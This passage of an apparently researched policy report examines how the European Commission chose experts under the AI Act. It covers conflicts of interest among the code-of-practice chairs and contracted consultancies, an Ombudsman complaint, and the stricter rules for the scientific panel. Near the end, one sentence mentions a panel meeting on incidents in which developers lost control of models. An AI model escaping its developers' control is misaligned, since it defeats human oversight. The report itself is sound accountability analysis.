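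There are respectable reasons for keeping declarations private, as they can contain details of a person's investments or family, and some volunteers might have withdrawn rather than see these online. But all the candidates had applied knowing that publication was possible. The office could also have published a shortened version with only the type of interest and the organisation concerned, leaving out sums and details of relatives.

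Secrecy did not serve the chairs particularly well either, since a published declaration with nothing troubling in it is the simplest answer to a vague suspicion. Initiative Urheberrecht's *Erste Einschätzung des finalen Code of Practice* (2025), an assessment by a German alliance of authors' and artists' organisations, lists the "problematic" make-up of the leadership among its criticisms of the drafting process, despite the formal requirement of independence. The alliance had its own stake in the Code. It wanted stronger rights for authors and complained that providers could ignore messages to the Code's contact point without consequences. Without the declarations, an outsider has no good way to judge whether its criticism of the leadership was fair.

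Anyone living in the EU can ask the Commission for the declarations under its rules on access to documents. The Commission could refuse in order to protect personal data, but it would have to weigh that protection against the purpose of the request. The advance warning given to the applicants who made the declarations would weigh somewhat in favour of disclosure.

Peukert disclosed whom he met. At least nine of his 34 meetings were with companies that build or distribute AI models, including OpenAI (twice), Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Alibaba. Five were with rightsholders or their associations, such as Getty Images and international music publishers, and four were with governments. Germany, Italy and Finland each discussed the final version with him in the last week of June, a few days before the closing plenary. The descriptions are too brief to show what anyone asked for or got. Most are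 just "Discussed 2nd draft" or similar.

The call did not require this, and no similar list from the other twelve is known. The list compares well with the official record of the provider workshops. The Commission repeated in December 2024 that all plenary participants would get the minutes, but sources told Corporate Europe Observatory the following spring that they had not received them.

### The consultancies and the Ombudsman complaint

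The best-documented dispute about conflicts of interest concerned the contractors who supported the drafting, not the chairs. The Commission had awarded the work, under an existing framework contract, to a consortium of the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a think tank in Brussels.

An earlier press report had stated that Wavestone had no model providers among its clients. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl challenged this in their investigation in spring 2025. They found commercial or membership ties to providers at all three organisations:

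| Organisation | Ties reported |
|---|---|
| Wavestone | Microsoft chose it in 2023 to help French companies adopt its AI assistant Copilot, and gave it a partner award at the end of 2024. It also worked with Google Cloud and was a partner of Amazon's cloud business. |
| Intellera | Accenture bought it in April 2024. Accenture described itself as a key partner of companies including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. |
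| CEPS | Its corporate members included Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Members paid €15,000 to €30,000 a year and could give input on its research priorities. |

These ties differed in kind. Wavestone earned money by helping companies use a product built on a general-purpose model, so rules that made such products more expensive or delayed them could have hurt its business. Intellera's tie came through its new owner. CEPS had many members with different interests, and a membership fee of that size is a weaker incentive than a line of business.

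The EU's Financial Regulation requires the Commission to reject a contractor whose conflicting interests could stop it from doing the work in an "independent, impartial and objective manner". The chairs' test uses almost the same wording. Kroet reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the Commission had also asked bidders whether they had a conflict of interest, and that its tender documents ruled out conflicting interests that might harm the work. The three organisations' answers are not known.

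Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management at the University of Vaasa in Finland, took a more cautious view than the campaign groups. He told them that the Commission has wide discretion in hiring consultants and that ties to an industry do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest. He thought such ties could still be a problem politically or democratically, even if they were legal. He considered it important to know whether the consortium had declared them and whether the Commission had checked.

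How much the ties mattered depends on what the contractors did. The call limited them to logistical and administrative tasks, and insiders told the campaign groups that the contractors managed relations with stakeholders, handled communications and collected questions before meetings. But the same insiders said the consortium would also review or summarise written comments that went into the drafting, which is closer to the substance of the code. Thirteen unpaid people with hundreds of submissions to read in a few weeks had good reason to rely on summaries, and a summary can make an objection look stronger or weaker than it was.

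This is a possible route for influence, but the investigation gives no example of a slanted summary. The chairs could also read the original comments, at least on the points they cared about most. The sources who described the contractors' work were anonymous, and Wavestone declined to say which tasks the consortium did, citing its customers' privacy. Intellera and CEPS did not respond to the groups.

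Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reported on 3 June 2025 that the two groups planned to file a formal complaint with the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, the next day. According to Kroet, the groups claimed that Wavestone and Intellera had a direct commercial interest in rules on general-purpose AI, and that the Commission should reject a consultancy with such an interest, so the complaint was about the Commission's decision to hire the two firms.

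The groups had a precedent in the BlackRock case. In November 2020 the previous Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, concluded that the Commission should have been more careful before hiring the asset manager for a study on environmental and social factors in banking supervision, according to Agence Europe's *Commission should have been “more vigilant” in the ‘BlackRock’ case*. She found that the Commission had not done enough to rule out legitimate doubts about a conflict of interest. Unlike the consortium, which supported the people writing the Code, BlackRock was hired to write the study itself. After complaints that included one from an MEP in 2023, the Ombudsman later opened another inquiry, into how the Commission had checked for conflicts before awarding a contract for a study on competition policy. The Commission defended itself by pointing to measures it had taken to limit the risk.

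The Commission is not known to have defended the 2025 contract in this way. It had not answered the campaign groups by the time they published their investigation, and in June the groups told Table.Media that it had not answered their follow-up questions either. The Commission denied their separate claim that technology companies had more access to the drafting than others, but that denial did not address the consultancies.

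The outcome of the complaint is also unclear. In spring 2026, Anjinho described three ongoing inquiries about AI in the EU administration, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*. One covers possible gaps between the AI Act and a related code of practice, including on reporting energy consumption, but none is about the contractors. She may have rejected or closed the complaint before then, or the groups may not have pursued it. Even a finding against the Commission would have come too late to affect the drafting, because the chairs presented the final Code a month after the planned filing date. The Ombudsman's recommendations are also not binding.

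## How the Commission's next expert appointments compare

The Commission has since chosen two more groups of independent experts under the AI Act. In November 2025 the AI Office put six people in charge of drafting a second code of practice, on marking and labelling AI-generated content. They are the closer comparison because they had nearly the same job as the 2024 chairs. In June 2026 the Commission appointed 60 people to a standing scientific panel, which advises on enforcement and does not draft codes, but has far more detailed rules on eligibility and conflicts of interest.

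### The 2025 call for drafters

The second code concerns Article 50 of the AI Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026. Providers of generative AI must make its output detectable by machine. Deployers, the companies and other bodies that use these systems, must disclose deepfakes and some AI-written texts on matters of public interest.

The AI Office opened the call on 4 September 2025. The original deadline was 2 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European AI Office announced drafting of Code of Practice*, but the European Commission's *Participate in the drawing-up of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 9 October, with no reason for the change. Applicants therefore had 35 days, compared with 26 in 2024, nearly all of them in August. The office then chose the six in 27 days, compared with 36 for the thirteen.

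The terms for chairs had changed little since the 2024 call. Werner (2025) summarised them in *EU AI Office Seeks Stakeholders for Code of Practice*, written for BABL AI, an AI auditing firm. Chairs and vice-chairs again had to be academics or independent experts and commit to unpaid weekly work, with some intensive periods. As in 2024, the office said it might publish their CVs and declarations of interests. A new rule barred anyone from being both a chair and an ordinary participant.

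It is harder to tell whether the office had added geography and gender to its published criteria. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2025) wrote in *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that they had been chosen for "expertise, experience, independence", taking into account their geographical and gender diversity. That closely follows what the chairs of the first Code wrote in March 2025. Other parts of the introduction, such as the complaint of "insufficient time" for detailed proposals, also resemble the earlier drafts, so someone probably adapted the old text. Werner's summary mentions neither geography nor gender, but it is short. Applicants may have had to guess that these would count, as they did in 2024.

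The office announced the names on 5 November 2025, the day of the kick-off plenary, so participants again had no chance to comment on them first. About 200 participants took part in the drafting, compared with nearly 1,000 in 2024. The workload per drafter was similar, though, at least at the start. The first consultation brought in 187 written submissions, or about 31 for each of the six drafters, compared with about 33 for each of the thirteen in 2024.

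This time the drafters finished roughly on schedule. The Commission had wanted the code by the beginning of June 2026, according to its *Guidelines and Code of Practice on transparent AI systems*, and published it on 10 June. The unpaid work lasted about 31 weeks, compared with just over 40 for the first Code.

### Who the six were

| Name | Role | Post | Country of post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalina Bontcheva | Chair, group 1 | Professor of text analytics, University of Sheffield | United Kingdom |
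| Dino Pedreschi | Vice-chair, group 1 | Professor of computer science, University of Pisa | Italy |
| Christian Riess | Vice-chair, group 1 | Professor of applied cryptography, FAU Erlangen-Nürnberg | Germany |
| Anja Bechmann | Chair, group 2 | Professor of media studies, Aarhus University | Denmark |
| Giovanni De Gregorio | Vice-chair, group 2 | Chair of law and technology, Católica, Lisbon | Portugal |
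| Madalina Botan | Vice-chair, group 2 | Associate professor and media researcher, SNSPA, Bucharest | Romania |

The source for the posts in group 2 is Aarhus University's *AU professor leads development of new EU code to ensure transparency*. The sources for group 1 are FAU's *AI needs a label* (2026), the University of Pisa's *Professor Dino Pedreschi has been appointed Vice-Chair of the EU working group* and the University of Sheffield's *Professor in Text Analytics Awarded Membership to DCMS College of Experts*. The Sheffield page is older, so Bontcheva's title may have changed.

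None of the thirteen from 2024 returned. Group 1 dealt with the technical marking of content and group 2 with the labels people see, and the AI Office matched the experts to these subjects fairly closely. *Experts named to lead EU generative AI code of practice* (Bertuzzi, 2025) described the first group's leaders as more technology-centred and the second's as having backgrounds in media studies and law. Riess's field, for example, is useful for digitally signed metadata. The only expert identified as a lawyer was in group 2, so computer scientists again drafted a technical part of a code with no lawyer in their group.

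The six were more senior than the thirteen and more uniformly academic. All of them held professorial posts or a named university chair, whereas only four of the thirteen had been professors. None of the people named on the title page came from a think tank or was a doctoral candidate. The University of Pisa's *EU AI Office Names Dino Pedreschi Vice-Chair of Working Group 1* reports that a postdoctoral researcher and a doctoral student supported Pedreschi. In 2024, people at that stage of their careers had been vice-chairs and received public credit for the text. An unpaid drafter whose department can lend assistants has an advantage over one without a department, and neither call addressed this.

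Three of the six were women, including both chairs. No official list of their nationalities has been found. By place of work, the group was much more European than its predecessor. Five of the six worked in the EU, compared with at least four of the earlier thirteen, and none worked in North America. Botan worked in Bucharest, and Romania is one of the states that have joined the EU since 2004. None of the earlier thirteen were citizens of those states. The subject may partly explain the difference, since research on disinformation and media is probably less concentrated in a few American and British institutions than research on the most advanced models.

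### The scientific panel

Article 68 of the AI Act provides for the panel. The Commission added detailed arrangements in Implementing Regulation 2025/454, published on 10 March 2025 according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. The call opened on 16 June and ran for 90 days.

The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) required candidates to have a doctorate in a relevant area or equivalent experience, and to show competence in at least one of eight areas of expertise. These areas include several subjects in which the thirteen had no stated background, such as internal audits, fundamental rights assessments and the protection of model weights against theft. Applicants also had to write up to two pages on their motivation, which was not part of the 2024 application.

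At least four-fifths of the panel's members should be nationals of the EU or of the European Free Trade Association countries in the European Economic Area (Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). The Commission's press release, *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025), referred loosely to "EU or EFTA Member States", which would add Switzerland. Each of these countries gets one to three seats, provided it has a suitable candidate and the panel still covers the necessary expertise. The call sets gender balance as an aim but gives no numerical target. The Commission later said it had preferred the underrepresented gender when candidates were equally qualified.

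The independence rule requires, at a minimum, that members not work for or have a contract with a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models from the day they apply until the end of their term. A past job does not disqualify anyone, but candidates must declare employment, consultancy, unpaid posts and research support from the previous five years, including support to their research institution, as well as their current investments. They must also disclose relevant circumstances of close relatives and update their declaration whenever something changes. The Commission can dismiss a member who no longer meets the independence requirements and appoint a replacement from a reserve list.

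Ordinary membership is unpaid, but members can claim travel costs. They receive a fee when they serve as rapporteur or contributor on a task the AI Office has requested, such as preparing an opinion. The chairs of the first Code received no fee for comparable work.

### The panel's members

The Commission announced the 60 members on 1 June 2026. They include 47 EU citizens, with at least one from every member state, plus an Icelander and a Norwegian. That makes 49, one more than the four-fifths rule requires. Eighteen of the 47 come from states that joined the EU since 2004. The Commission appointed one expert from Malta and one from Cyprus, although Zenner had doubted that each country could supply a suitable one.

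The rule is based on nationality, so it does not determine how many members work in the EU. ELLIS (2026) describes Alessandro Abate as "representing" Italy and José Hernández-Orallo as "representing" Spain, though they work at Oxford and Cambridge and all members serve in a personal capacity. The panel's chair, the Irish researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, is also at Cambridge. A Ukrainian and an Egyptian member work in Tübingen, Germany, but fill two of the places for people from elsewhere.

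Four of the thirteen drafters of the first Code are on the panel: Yoshua Bengio, Matthias Samwald, Markus Anderljung and Céline Castets-Renard. Their 2024 declarations have not been published, but the Commission has published the panel members' declarations online with their biographies. The panel form covers the previous five years, so it includes any jobs, consultancy and research support these four had while drafting the Code. It would not show shares they sold before filling it in, and the other nine drafters have made no such public declaration.

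### Why the panel could have stricter rules

The first reason is that Article 68 sets requirements for the panel's members, while Article 56 left the terms for the first Code's chairs to the AI Office. Under Article 68, members must be independent of AI providers and declare their interests publicly. The article also provides for fair representation of genders and countries. The AI Office published its call for the first Code's chairs two days before the Act entered into force.

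The panel's selection process would also have been too slow for the Code. The Commission took 22 months from the Act's entry into force to fill the panel, including about eight and a half months between the application deadline and the announcement. The first Code was due nine months after entry into force. If the office had taken 22 months to appoint the Code's chairs, they would have started work ten months after the providers' duties began to apply.

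Strict rules also matter more for a standing body. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), a simple majority of members can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a dangerous model, which lets the Commission demand information from the provider or evaluate the model. Members may see confidential material, and they serve renewable two-year terms. A member with a contract at a rival company could do real damage. In October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

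And a rule of one to three members per country needs far more seats than either drafting team had.

These reasons don't explain everything. A duty to update declarations and a promise to publish them both take little time to introduce, and they work as well for six people as for 60. The Commission had its five-year form ready in June 2025, almost three months before it opened the call for the second code. According to Werner, publishing the drafters' declarations was still optional in September.

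### The three appointments side by side

| | First Code, 2024 | Marking and labelling code, 2025 | Scientific panel, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts appointed | 13 | 6 | 60 |
| Time to apply | 26 days | 35 days | 90 days |
| Time to select | 36 days | 27 days | 260 days |
| Minimum qualification | None | None known | Doctorate or equivalent experience |
| Geography | Named as an aim afterwards | Named as a factor afterwards | Four-fifths rule; one to three seats per country |
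| Gender | Named as an aim afterwards | Named as a factor afterwards | Balance as a written aim |
| Ties to AI providers | No interest that "could affect" impartiality | Declaration of interests; no fixed limit known | No job or contract during application and term |
| Updating declarations | No duty in the call | No duty known | Required |
| Publishing declarations | Optional, apparently not done | Optional | Required and done |
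| Pay | None | None | Fees for assigned tasks; travel costs |
| Replacing members | No rule in the call | No rule known | Dismissal rules and reserve list |

The Commission closed gaps with written rules almost exclusively for the panel. Panel candidates knew before applying that nationality and gender would count, which ties would exclude them, and that their declarations would go online. People who volunteered to draft the second code got more time to apply, at a better time of year, but apparently few of these assurances. Improvements in that group's make-up, such as equal numbers of women and men, came from choices that the AI Office made and is not obliged to repeat. The Commission has not said whether criticism of the 2024 appointments influenced any of the changes.

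The panel's rules would probably have changed the group of thirteen only slightly. The group fell just short of the four-fifths minimum, and Germany would have exceeded its limit if Daniel Privitera, a dual citizen, had counted as German. The two doctoral candidates would have needed to show equivalent experience. Alexander Zacherl's past job at DeepMind would not have disqualified him, but he would have had to declare it if he had held it within the previous five years.

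In all three cases, the Commission's announcements do not give the number of applicants or name the people who assessed them, so outsiders still cannot tell how selective the Commission was. None of the known rules takes account of where an expert works. The panel's ban on jobs and contracts with providers ends with the member's term, and drafting a code of practice is still unpaid.
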